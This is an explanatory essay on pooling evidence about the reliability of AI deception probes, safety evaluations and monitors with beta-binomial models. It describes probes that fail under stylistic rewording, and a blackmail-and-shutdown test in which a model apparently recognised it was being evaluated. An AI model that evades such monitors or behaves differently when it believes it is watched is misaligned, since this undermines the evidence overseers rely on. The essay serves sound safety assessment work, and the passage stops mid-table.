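# Hierarchical Bayesian pooling of reliability across probes, evaluations and monitors

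## What does it mean to pool the reliability of an AI evidence method?

Hierarchical Bayesian pooling is a statistical technique for estimating several related quantities together, such as the batting averages of a league's players or the death rates of a group of hospitals. Each estimate draws on its own data and on data from the rest of the group. The more alike the group's members appear to be, the more each estimate relies on the others' data. In AI safety, the technique can be used to estimate the reliability of tools of the same kind, such as lie detectors for language models. It can help us judge how much less to trust the other tools when one proves unreliable.

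Suppose a developer uses a deception probe to monitor Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, instead of the answer's text. The developer followed a recipe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose steps *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes. The developer presented simple factual statements to the model as its own replies, each once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive, and recorded the activations. The developer then trained a logistic regression on the activations to tell the two conditions apart.

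In its first tests the recipe scored above 0.96 AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one (0.5 is guessing). *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites 0.999 for Llama 3.3 70B. Natarajan and colleagues then tried the recipe, with its default prompts, on Google's Gemma 2 9B. On one set of questions, where the model knew the facts but had an incentive to lie, the probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The developer's own probe hasn't changed, but has the developer learned something about it?

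### The tools and the argument that rests on them

AI companies now use probes outside research. Google has put them into production deployments of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Anthropic uses them as guardrails that flag trouble before an answer reaches the user, as Booth reported for TIME in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*.

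A safety evaluation puts a model in a chosen situation to see what it does. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes one that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and the testers check whether it resorts to blackmail. Claude refused to blackmail the engineer. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a tool that translates activations into English produced phrases such as "safety evaluation context". The pass may therefore be weaker evidence of how Claude behaves outside tests than it appears.

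A monitor checks a model while it is in use and flags possible problems. It may read the model's outputs or its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers. A probe that runs during deployment is also a monitor, so the categories overlap.

Developers can gather such evidence into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry introduced the form in 1965. An AI safety case might claim that a model rarely deceives its operators because a probe flagged no deception in a million conversations. That result supports the claim only if the probe would have flagged a lie. Every argument of this kind has a premise about the tool's reliability. Support for that premise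 usually comes partly from tests of the tool itself and partly from the reputation of similar tools, so failures of similar tools elsewhere can also weaken the safety case.

### Method, instance, test case

A *method* is a kind of safety evidence, such as linear deception probes, alignment audits or chain-of-thought monitors. An *instance* is one particular probe, evaluation or monitor built by that method and applied to a given model and setting. The definition includes the setting because scores can depend heavily on it. Natarajan and colleagues ran the same default probe on ten datasets with one model, which counts as ten instances here, and its scores ranged from 0.374 to 0.984.

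A *test case* is one trial of an instance on an example whose right answer is known. *Reliability* is the probability that the instance gives the right verdict on a test case. When misses and false alarms matter differently, reliability is split into a detection rate (the share of real deception that the instance flags) and a false-alarm rate (the share of honest behaviour that it flags). AUROC differs from reliability because it measures how well scores rank cases. A verdict also needs a threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still give many wrong verdicts if its threshold is badly placed.

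A method's *track record* is its results so far, meaning the number of instances tested, *k*, and the number of test cases for each, *n*.

### From counts to beliefs

If an instance has reliability θ and is tested on *n* independent cases, the number of right verdicts *y* follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly *y* is C(n, y) θʸ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʸ. The factor C(n, y) counts the orders in which *y* right verdicts can fall among *n* cases. An instance with reliability 0.8 gets exactly eight out of ten right 30% of the time, and five or fewer about 3% of the time. The formula requires that θ stay fixed and that the cases be independent, which ten paraphrases of one question are not.

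In practice we know the counts but not θ, so we describe our uncertainty about θ with a beta distribution, one of a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ and a mean of a/(a + b). The sum a + b is the *concentration*, ν. The larger ν is, the more tightly the curve is concentrated around its mean.

Take someone who expects a new probe to be right about 80% of the time and expresses that belief as Beta(8, 2), which has ν = 10. The probe then gets five of ten test cases right. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier belief by the probability of the result:

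θ⁷(1 − θ)¹ × θ⁵(1 − θ)⁵ = θ¹²(1 − θ)⁶

The product is the curve of Beta(13, 7), with mean 13/20 = 0.65. The update adds the number of right verdicts to *a* and the number of wrong ones to *b*. Here the estimate is exactly halfway between the expected 0.80 and the observed 0.50, because the earlier belief, with ν = 10, has the same weight as the ten test cases.

This doesn't explain where the Beta(8, 2) came from. If it was based on the record of other probes, their failures should change it.

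### Ignore the others, merge them, or pool partially

A tutorial for the statistical software Stan illustrates the choice with baseball data that Efron and Morris made famous in 1975. The data cover eighteen players, each with 45 times at bat. Roberto Clemente had the best start, with 18 hits, and the problem is to estimate how good a hitter he was.

*No pooling* estimates each player from his own results alone, which gives Clemente 0.40. *Complete pooling* merges all the data, as if one player had batted 810 times, and gives all eighteen players 0.27. *Partial pooling* estimates each player from his own results and the others', with more weight on the others the more alike the players are, and gives Clemente 0.32. A hand calculation comes close to this figure. The fitted distribution of players has a mean of 0.27 and a median concentration of about 64, so it counts as much as 64 times at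 bat. Combining it with Clemente's 18 hits in 45 times at bat gives (64 × 0.27 + 18)/(64 + 45) ≈ 0.32.

Clemente hit at a rate of 0.35 for the rest of the season, closest to the partially pooled figure. Over all eighteen players, however, partial and complete pooling do about equally well. Each misses the later averages by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 for no pooling. These players were so alike that merging them added little error, but merging instances that differ more would add a good deal.

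With no pooling, the developer treats the Gemma failure as irrelevant to the Llama probe. With complete pooling, every wrong verdict on Gemma counts against the Llama probe exactly as if the Llama probe had given it. Both assumptions are hard to believe for two tools built with the same recipe on different models. No pooling also offers no way to predict a group that is missing from the data, as *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) points out in an example about eight schools. Someone who treats instances as unrelated therefore can't use the record to judge an untested one.

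AI evaluators have begun to use partial pooling, mostly at a lower level than the one discussed here. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, pool across questions, subject areas and models, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. They warn that statistical models without pooling tend to produce overconfident conclusions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work, fitted separate and partially pooled models to its five tasks and selected a pooled one for its predictions. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use beta and binomial distributions much as above. Their instances are single questions or prompts, but the algebra is the same when the units are whole probes.

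### A model with two levels

Partial pooling assumes that test results arise in two stages. A method has a distribution of reliabilities, and the true reliability of each probe built with it is, in effect, one draw from that distribution. Testers then run the probe on *n* cases, and the results also vary by chance.

Two numbers describe the top level. The *method-level mean*, *m*, is the average reliability of the method's instances. The *between-instance variance* is how much true reliability varies across instances, excluding chance variation in test results. For a beta distribution, it equals m(1 − m)/(ν + 1). It cannot exceed m(1 − m), its value when every instance is either always right or always wrong. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ = 1/(ν + 1), is the variance as a share of that maximum, and ranges from 0 for equally reliable instances up to 1. If a method's reliabilities follow Beta(8,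 2), ρ is 1/11, or about 0.09.

A common alternative, the random-effects model, puts a normal distribution with variance τ² on the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)). With this model and its own starting assumptions, Stan's estimate for Clemente drops from 0.32 to 0.29 on the same data.

We use the failed probe's results to estimate its own reliability, use that to estimate the method's distribution of reliability, and use that distribution to estimate the reliability of the developer's probe. Information is lost in the first two steps. A handful of test cases provides little information about the failed probe, and if instances vary widely, we learn little about the method even from knowing one instance's reliability exactly, which is why statisticians count *effective* test cases. In the limit of identical instances, no information is lost in the second step, and the model reduces to complete pooling.

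Pooling treats probes as draws from a common distribution, although researchers don't pick probes at random but build each one in the light of the last. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) addresses the same difficulty in medical trials by appealing to *exchangeability*. Instances are exchangeable for someone who, before seeing results, has no reason to expect one to be more reliable than another. Formally, that person's joint probability distribution for the reliabilities stays the same however the labels are shuffled. This judgement of similarity doesn't require random sampling. It also doesn't make the instances independent, because one instance's failure is informative about the others when the person could not tell them apart beforehand.

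Instances of a method can stop being exchangeable when we learn more about them. Kumar trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models that scored at least 0.998 on clean data. On the largest model, they fell to chance level when the text was written in a style such as pirate talk or verse. Probes also trained on four such styles averaged about 0.98 on four styles they had not seen. Anyone who knows how each probe was trained has reason to expect more of the second kind, and should pool within each group or model the difference. Even then, no test certifies that the probes within a group are exchangeable. *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* makes the same point about pooling clinical trials.

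### Four quantities that one failure can move

"Trust in the method" is ambiguous, and a small model shows how much. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that every instance of the method has reliability 0.9, and assigns the other 20% to the possibility that half the instances have reliability 0.9 and half have reliability 0.5, no better than chance. The developer's own probe has got 18 of 20 test cases right. The developer then learns that another instance got only 5 of 10 right.

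| Quantity | Before the news | After |
|---|---|---|
| Method-level mean | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Between-instance variance (expected) | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Chance that the next instance is a coin-flipper | 6% | 46% |
| Reliability of the developer's own probe | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The failure raises the probability that the method is patchy from 11% to 91%, and the first three rows follow from that. The mean falls by less than a fifth, while the variance grows about eightfold. The third row is a form of *next-instance prediction*, the distribution of reliability to expect from a new, untested instance. The mean is a poor substitute for this distribution because no instance in this model has a reliability of 0.72. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of trials that have the same estimated mean and standard error. One contains eight trials that agree with each other, and the other, which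 they constructed, contains eighty that disagree widely. A doctor would draw quite different conclusions from the two sets.

The estimate in the last row hardly changes because the developer's probe got 18 of 20 test cases right. Someone guessing by coin flip would get exactly 18 of 20 right about once in 5,500 attempts. If the developer had run only two test cases and the probe had got both right, the same news would have lowered the estimate from 0.89 to 0.81.

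That protection covers only the setting the developer tested. If the deployed model faces a kind of pressure to lie that those 20 cases didn't include, the developer is relying on a new instance, and the 46% in the third row applies. It could be even worse if the failure came from a shared flaw, a single cause that makes many instances unreliable together.

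## How much does the number of instances already tested matter?

A developer who relies on an untested instance has only the method's track record to go on. One failure lowers the estimated share of instances that work by less when that record is long than when it is short. But the failure multiplies the estimated share that fail by almost the same factor, however long the record is.

The simplest model gives each instance one of two labels: it works or it fails. Taken literally, a working instance is always right and a failed one always wrong, so ρ is 1 and the method-level mean *m* is the share of instances that work. The assessor doesn't know *m* and starts with a belief about it, the *prior*, of the form Beta(a, b). The update works as it did for a single probe, with whole instances in place of test cases. After *k* instances that all worked, the belief is Beta(a + k, b), and the estimate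 of *m* is

(a + k)/(a + b + k)

If the next instance fails, the belief becomes Beta(a + k, b + 1), and the estimate drops to

(a + k)/(a + b + k + 1)

The failure adds one to the estimate's denominator and nothing to its numerator, so the estimate drops less as *k* grows. The estimate is also the probability that the next instance works.

### The rule of succession

An assessor who considers every value of *m* equally likely at the outset sets a = b = 1, the uniform prior. The first formula then becomes (k + 1)/(k + 2), the *rule of succession*, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) recount his sunrise example in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*. Laplace took history to be 5,000 years long, counted 1,826,213 consecutive daily sunrises, and put the odds on another at 1,826,214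 to 1.

| Successes before the failure | Share working, before and after | Share failing, before and after | Growth in share failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 → 0.71 | 17% → 29% | 1.71 times |
| 20 | 0.955 → 0.913 | 4.5% → 8.7% | 1.91 times |
| 100 | 0.990 → 0.981 | 0.98% → 1.94% | 1.98 times |

After k successes and no failures, the estimated share of bad instances is 1/(k + 2). A failure on the next instance raises it to 2/(k + 3), which is nearly double even when k is large. The uniform prior counts as one imagined success and one imagined failure, so the first real failure raises the failure count from one to two. The estimate returns to its earlier value only after k + 1 further successes.

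### Which description a decision needs

Both descriptions are right. After 20 successes, the failure moves about four percentage points of probability from "works" to "fails", which is a small change relative to the 95% chance of success but a large one relative to the 4.5% chance of failure. Someone deciding which method to keep developing might reasonably look at the chance of success, since most of the method's instances will still work.

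Where a failed instance could lead to catastrophe, the expected harm is proportional to the share of instances that fail, so it nearly doubles too. Safety engineers state their requirements as failure probabilities. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, cite a claimed failure probability of one in a billion per demand for the combined control and instrumentation safety systems of a British nuclear reactor design. Doubling that probability would change the probability of success only in the ninth decimal place.

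A doubled risk doesn't always change what the developer should do, though. Suppose the developer can either trust a probe or pay for human review. If the harm from a failed probe would be 15 times the cost of review, trusting the probe is worthwhile as long as its chance of failing is below 1/15, or 6.7%. One failure after 20 successes raises the estimate above that threshold. If the harm would be 1,000 times the cost, the threshold is 0.1%, and under the uniform prior the estimate falls that low only after 998 straight successes. No developer has tested that many deception probes, so paying for review was the right choice even before the failure.

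The number of new instances also matters. Under the uniform prior, after *k* successes and no failures, the chance that the next *z* instances all work is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *z* + 1). *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses this formula. If a safety case needs ten new probes to work, the chance that all ten do is 68% after 20 successes, and 47% if there has also been one failure.

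A cautious developer might prefer an upper limit on the failure rate to the average estimate. A popular one is the rule of three, which Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) examine in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*: after *n* trials without an event, 3/n is roughly a 95% upper limit on its probability. But Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that this caution can make an alarm easier to dismiss. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-alarm rate puts her chance of having the disorder below 2%, while using the average estimate, 1 in 14,000, puts it at 5.3%. A developer who rounds up a monitor's false-alarm rate will likewise discount real warnings of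 deception.

### How the prior sets the size of the jump

For a general prior, the first failure raises the estimated failure rate from b/(a + b + k) to (b + 1)/(a + b + k + 1). With a long record, the rate grows by a factor close to (b + 1)/b, so the factor depends almost entirely on *b*, the number of imagined failures in the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, sets a = b = ½, so the first failure nearly triples the rate.

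One failure may barely change the estimate from a confident prior, but that depends on the expected failure rate. Beta(80, 20) and Beta(99, 1) each have the weight of 100 imagined instances. One failure nearly doubles the expected failure rate under Beta(99, 1), from 1% to about 2%, but raises it only from 20% to about 20.8% under Beta(80, 20).

Some people go further and give nonzero probability to the idea that *every* instance works. The uniform prior gives it none, even after a million successes. J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative in 1932. In the version that Wagenmakers and colleagues set out, half the initial belief goes to "every instance works" and the other half is spread uniformly over *m*. After *k* successes, the chance that the next instance fails is 1/(k + 2)², because the successes raise both the probability that every instance works and the estimate of *m*. If the next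 instance does fail, "every instance works" is refuted, and the chance that the one after it fails jumps to 2/(k + 3), the same as under the uniform prior.

| Prior | Share failing after 20 successes | After one failure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(80, 20) | 16.7% | 17.4% | 1.04 times |
| Uniform | 4.5% | 8.7% | 1.9 times |
| Beta(99, 1) | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.0 times |
| Jeffreys | 2.4% | 6.8% | 2.9 times |
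| Haldane | 0.2% | 8.7% | 42 times |

Under Haldane's prior, a longer record makes the failure *more* damaging, with about 200-fold growth after 100 successes. The developer in the earlier example, who was 80% sure that all instances were equally good, had a belief of this kind, so one bad result greatly changed the estimated chance of a coin-flipper. Much of the growth factor reflects how optimistic the assessor was beforehand, since the Haldane and uniform assessors' estimates differ more than twentyfold before the failure but are identical after it.

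### Where could a defensible prior come from?

The easiest choice is a default prior, but different defaults give different answers when failures are rare. Martin and colleagues ask why this should happen with two priors that are both meant to express ignorance, given the same data. Draft guidance on Bayesian clinical trials from the FDA, the US drug regulator, does not rank the approaches to a "noninformative" prior, and warns that such priors can have a large effect when the data carry little information. Winkler and colleagues add that the symmetric defaults put half their probability on failure rates above 50%, which is absurd for most medical products. I think this is less absurd for a new kind of AI evidence, because it is quite possible that most instances will fail outside the conditions their builders tried.

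A predecessor's record can supply a better prior. Winkler and colleagues consider a new X-ray contrast agent given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, so they centre the prior on that rate. They also assume a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is less than five times the old one. The resulting beta prior carries as much weight as data from 28 patients with 0.042 reactions among them. After the 167 patients, the estimated risk is 0.022%. If the next patient reacted, it would rise to 0.53%, about 25 times as high. The old agent's record justifies the prior's centre, but the size of that jump depends mostly on the prior's spread, which is a judgement.

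The same approach could work for probes. Suppose 17 of 20 probes of an older design worked, and an assessor counts each as half an instance of the new design. The prior is then Beta(8.5, 1.5). After 20 successes with the new design, one failure raises the estimated share that fail from 5.0% to 8.1%. Critics can dispute the weight of one half because the assessor has stated it explicitly.

Without a predecessor, the assessor has to ask experts. Zhao and colleagues doubt that experts can supply a whole distribution, so they ask for one or two points on it and use the most pessimistic prior that fits. Their instances are safety systems built by one process, each either "perfect" or not. When the expert gives a single point, such as a 5% chance that fewer than 90% of systems are perfect, no number of successes updates the pessimistic prior. With a second point (a 10% chance that fewer than 99%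 are perfect), ten systems that each pass 10,000 tests reduce the 5% chance to 2.1%. Fifty such systems reduce it to 0.05%, but running a hundred times as many tests on the original ten leaves it at 2.1%.

In that example, an imperfect system failed once in 1,000 demands, so 10,000 tests were enough to expose almost any bad one. When imperfect systems failed only once in a million demands, testing fifty systems 10,000 times each barely reduced the doubt, but longer testing reduced it a lot. We learn more about a method from testing more instances only if the tests are long enough to catch the bad ones.

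The assessor should fix the prior before the results come in, whatever its source. In its draft, the FDA asks trial sponsors to specify and justify their priors in the protocol. This matters at least as much here, because anyone who picks a prior after the failure can choose a growth factor anywhere from 1.04 to 42.

### What the rule takes for granted

Wagenmakers and colleagues describe a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti: if someone regards an endless series of pass/fail results as exchangeable, their probabilities are the same as if a chance of success, *m*, had first been drawn at random and each result then drawn independently with that chance. Judging the instances exchangeable thus justifies the form of the model, but it doesn't determine the prior on *m*.

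The rule also uses only the count, ignoring anything else we know. Laplace recognized this problem, writing that the odds on tomorrow's sunrise would be incomparably greater for someone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. Understanding can also reduce confidence. An engineer who knows why a probe failed may have good reason to expect the next one to fail too, whatever the count.

Successes also can't separate two hypotheses that both predict them, a weakness that Martin and colleagues trace to the philosopher Karl Popper. In their example, observers work only in Raleigh and see only white swans. Each sighting fits "all swans are white" and "all swans are black, except in Raleigh" equally well, so the odds between the two never change. Similarly, if testers try probes only on lies that a model is instructed to tell, a twentieth success adds nothing to the case that probes catch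 lies the model tells without instruction.

The labels can be wrong. A success may mean only that the instance hasn't failed yet, as Zhao and colleagues stress, and developers may leave failures unreported. The first problem does little harm to the near-doubling result in a simple example. Suppose that a working instance never errs, a bad one errs on one case in ten, and testers give each instance ten cases. A bad instance then passes all ten 35% of the time. After 20 apparent successes, the uniform prior gives a share failing of 7.0% instead of 4.5%, and one exposed failure raises it to 13.4%. Both estimates are about 1.5 times what they would be if the labels were correct, but the exposed failure still multiplies the estimate by 1.91.

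The more serious objection is that a pass/fail label discards how badly an instance failed. With a bar at 80% correct, an instance that scores 79% counts against the method as much as one that scores 30%. The choice of bar can also decide the result. Natarajan and colleagues obtained ten scores for one model. With a bar of 0.35, all ten are successes, and the rule of succession estimates that 92% of instances work. With a bar of 0.99, all ten are failures, and the estimate is 8%. Keeping each instance's count of right and wrong verdicts removes the need for a bar, but it requires a model of how much reliability varies across instances.

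## How does variation between instances limit what one failure can say?

The beta-binomial model uses a beta distribution for real differences in reliability between instances and a binomial distribution for chance in test results. How much one failure lowers the estimate for the method depends on ρ, the intraclass correlation, and on how many test cases each instance received. The calculations below assume ρ is known, although in practice the assessor has to estimate it from the same record.

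### Luck and real differences

A beta distribution with mean *m* and concentration ν is Beta(νm, ν(1 − m)). *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this form for a language model's reliability in different subdomains. Averaging the binomial formula over the curve gives the probability that an instance gets exactly *y* of *n* cases right:

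P(y) = C(n, y) × B(νm + y, ν(1 − m) + n − y) / B(νm, ν(1 − m))

Here B(a, b) is the beta function, the area under θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ between 0 and 1.

If a method has m = 0.95 and ν = 9, so that ρ = 0.1, about one instance in 136 will get five or fewer of ten cases right. If every instance had a reliability of exactly 0.95, that would happen about once in 15,700 tests. An assessor who expects variation should therefore be much less surprised by one very low score. Perfect scores are also more common when instances vary, at 70% instead of 60%.

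We can also read ρ as the correlation between two verdicts from the same instance. In this example, a new instance has a 5% chance of getting its first case wrong. If it does, the chance that it gets the second wrong rises to 14.5%, because the first error suggests that the instance is unreliable. Further errors from that instance partly repeat the same information.

The variance of an instance's score, y/n, has two parts. Real differences between instances contribute ρm(1 − m). Luck contributes θ(1 − θ)/n for an instance with reliability θ, and we need the average of this over all instances. The average of θ² is m² + ρm(1 − m), so the average of θ(1 − θ) is

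m − m² − ρm(1 − m) = (1 − ρ)m(1 − m)

Adding the two parts gives

ρm(1 − m) + (1 − ρ)m(1 − m)/n = m(1 − m)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

More test cases reduce only the part of the variation in scores that comes from luck. In the example, scores on 50 cases have a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points. With 1,000 cases it is 6.9 points, and it cannot go lower because the instances' true reliabilities differ by that much.

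### What a test case is worth

Suppose testers could afford to build a new probe for every test case. The verdicts would be independent, and the average of N verdicts would have variance m(1 − m)/N. Setting this equal to the variance of one instance's score gives the number of *effective test cases* behind that score:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, this number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, which equals ν + 1. An instance tested on *n* cases reaches a fraction n/(n + ν) of that ceiling. With ρ = 0.1 the ceiling is 10, so 50 cases give 8.5 and 1,000 cases give 9.9. Testing one bad probe on 1,000 cases therefore improves our estimate of the method's mean only slightly more than testing it on 50.

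The ceiling can be very low. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models judge ten times whether each answer to a set of reasoning questions was correct. On the easier of two question sets, a model's ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the model with the most correlated ratings under the standard prompt, the formula implies that ten more ratings would raise the equivalent number of independent ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123.

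Ignoring the correlation made their conclusions badly overconfident. They used a binomial model to estimate how often each judge accepted wrong answers. Its 95% intervals missed the true rate, as measured by human labels, in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Beta-binomial intervals contained the true rate in 90% of combinations on the easier question set but only 57% on the harder one. Most of the misses on the harder set came from judges that accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, which the statistical model did not allow for.

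Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same limit in a coding benchmark. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, under two prompts. Among the 14 models with comparable settings, the median correlation (ρ) between runs of one problem was 0.74. Unlimited reruns could therefore reduce the variance of a typical model's score by a factor of at most 1.34 (1/ρ) and narrow its confidence interval by about 14%. Both studies measured repeated attempts at a single item, so we can't infer ρ for deception probes from their correlations.

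Medical researchers face this problem when they randomise whole groups of patients. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial of support workers for new mothers that could have only 20 midwifery teams per arm. The researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. Randomising women individually would have required 385 per arm. Randomising teams required more than 385 × ρ teams per arm, however many women each team recruited, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes for women in the same team. If ρ was 0.005, the minimum was two teams, and 20 teams needed only 22 women each. If ρ was 0.07, the minimum was 27 teams, so 20 teams could not provide the 80% chance the researchers wanted.

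The same rule applies to probes. If ρ = 0.1, testers need more than 20 instances to estimate a method's mean as precisely as they could from 200 independent cases. With 20 or fewer, they can't reach that precision by running longer tests on each instance.

Building more instances costs money, so the best design depends on prices. Zhou and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of runs per problem, and it carries over directly. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate of the method's mean comes from giving each instance about

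√(ν × cost of an instance / cost of a test case)

cases. With ν = 9, if building a probe costs as much as running 100 test cases, the best number is 30 cases per probe. A developer who has already run 30 cases on each should spend the next part of the budget on another probe.

### One failure with a thousand test cases

Suppose nine instances each score about 95% on 50 cases. A tenth instance scores 55%, and the testers run it on 1,000 cases to be sure. How far should the estimate of the method's mean fall?

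Each score's variance is m(1 − m) divided by its effective number of test cases. The weighted average therefore has the smallest variance when each instance's weight is proportional to that number. Before the failure, the estimate is 0.95 for any value of ρ.

| ρ | 50 cases are worth | 1,000 cases are worth | Weight of the failing instance | Mean after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 69% | 0.67 |
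| 0.01 | 34 | 91 | 23% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 11.5% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 10.2% | 0.91 |

The top row shows complete pooling, which treats all 1,450 cases as trials of one tool, so the failing instance counts for more than the other nine together. With only a little variation between instances (ρ = 0.01), the estimate moves most of the way from 0.67 to 0.91, the plain average of the ten scores.

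If all ten instances had received the same number of cases, ρ would not affect this weighted average. Each instance would have the same number of effective cases, so one failure among *k* sound instances would have a weight of 1/(k + 1). Here that is one tenth, and the mean would fall to 0.91. The precision of the estimate would still depend on ρ. With 50 cases per instance, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points at ρ = 0, 3.1 at ρ = 0.1 and 6.5 at ρ = 0.5.

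Variation can also make a failure count for more. Suppose the nine sound instances have 1,000 cases each and the tenth got 5 of its 10 cases right. Complete pooling gives the failure a weight of 0.1% and leaves the mean at 0.95. At ρ = 0.1 its weight is 5.6% and the mean is 0.92, and at ρ = 0.5 they are 9.2% and 0.91. A developer can dismiss the failure as five wrong verdicts among nine thousand cases only if the instances are nearly identical. Raising ρ moves the weights towards equality, so a heavily tested failure affects the mean less and a lightly tested one affects it more.

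Unequal testing is likely in practice, because testers tend to look harder at a tool that has failed, and some evaluation software automates this. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a procedure that stops testing items once a model behaves consistently on them and devotes the remaining effort to the uncertain ones. This makes sample sizes uneven, which is when partial pooling is particularly useful, according to the paper.

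Testing a tool more because it failed can also bias the pooled estimate. In *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of pooling methods in economics, Hull and Kolesár (2026) point out that the standard model assumes "precision independence", meaning that a unit's true value is unrelated to how precisely we measured it. This assumption fails for schools if better schools attract more pupils. If testers give bad probes more cases, it fails for probes too, and complete pooling then makes the method look worse than it is. Nearly equal weights, such as those at ρ = 0.1, reduce this bias.

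The table's estimates use only the mean and variance of the scores, not the shape of their distribution. An assessor could instead choose the *m* that makes the ten observed counts most probable under the full beta-binomial formula. That gives 0.89 at ρ = 0.1, close to the table's 0.90, but 0.73 at ρ = 0.5. A beta distribution with mean 0.91 and ρ = 0.5 puts about 65% of instances above a reliability of 0.99. Nine scores clustered at 95% fit that distribution poorly, and a lower mean makes them more probable. If the two calculations disagree this much, an assessor should doubt the assumed ρ or the beta shape before trusting either answer.

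Variation between instances adds uncertainty when the safety case depends on the method in general, because the ten existing probes are a small sample of those the method could produce. If the developer will use only those ten, the only uncertainty left comes from luck in testing. In the coding benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found that treating every run as independent produced intervals about half as wide as they should be for performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as they should be for performance on the same 99 problems.

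### The failing instance's own estimate

The extra cases on the failing probe do make the estimate of that probe's reliability more precise. Its 55% score on 1,000 cases has a standard error of only 1.6 percentage points. With fewer cases, partial pooling mixes the probe's own score with the method's mean.

Suppose the assessor knows *m* and ν, and the instance gets *x* of *n* cases right. Updating Beta(νm, ν(1 − m)) with these counts, by the same rule as for a single probe, gives a mean of

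(νm + x)/(ν + n)

The estimate gives the instance's own score a weight of n/(n + ν) and the method's mean, m, a weight of ν/(n + ν). With m = 0.95 and ν = 9, a probe that gets 5 of 10 cases right has an estimated reliability of (8.55 + 5)/19 = 0.71. The table gives the estimates for probes that get exactly half their cases right.

| Test cases | Weight of own score | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
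| 2 | 18% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 53% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 85% | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.50 |

If the developer requires an estimated reliability of 0.70, the probe that got 5 of 10 right passes only because of the other probes' results.

The count *n* can also overstate how many independent cases a test contains. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped similar prompts in tests of models' resistance to attack and found that standard analyses overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the upper end, ten cases would count as fewer than two, and the pooled estimate for the failing probe would rise from 0.71 to about 0.88 because the method's mean would get more weight. A similar correction to a test of 1,000 cases would hardly change that test's contribution to the method's mean at ρ = 0.1, because its effective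 cases would drop only from 9.9 to 9.5.

If reliabilities follow this beta distribution, the estimate of 0.71 is right on average, because instances that get 5 of 10 right have a mean reliability of 0.71. But suppose that 2.3% of instances have reliability 0.5 and all the others have reliability 0.961. The mean is still 0.95 and ρ is still 0.1, but a probe that gets 5 of 10 right is now almost certainly one of the 2.3%, and its estimated reliability is 0.50. The beta estimate is too high in this case because it assumes that reliability varies smoothly, with many mediocre instances between the good and the terrible ones. The assessor can't tell from *m* and ρ alone whether that assumption is true.

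### Better on average, worse for some

In *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018) compared pooled and separate estimates of how often five types of component failed while running in American nuclear plants, using the US nuclear regulator's database. They estimated each plant's failure rate from its 1998 to 2000 data and checked the estimates against its record from 2001 to 2015. Because the data were failures per hour, they used gamma and Poisson distributions instead of beta and binomial ones, but their model had the same two levels.

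The best pooling methods had the smallest typical errors, sometimes about half those of separate estimates, but they didn't help every plant. The table compares separate estimates with the paper's own pooling method, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution across plants.

| Component | Plants | Plants where pooling was worse |
|---|---|---|
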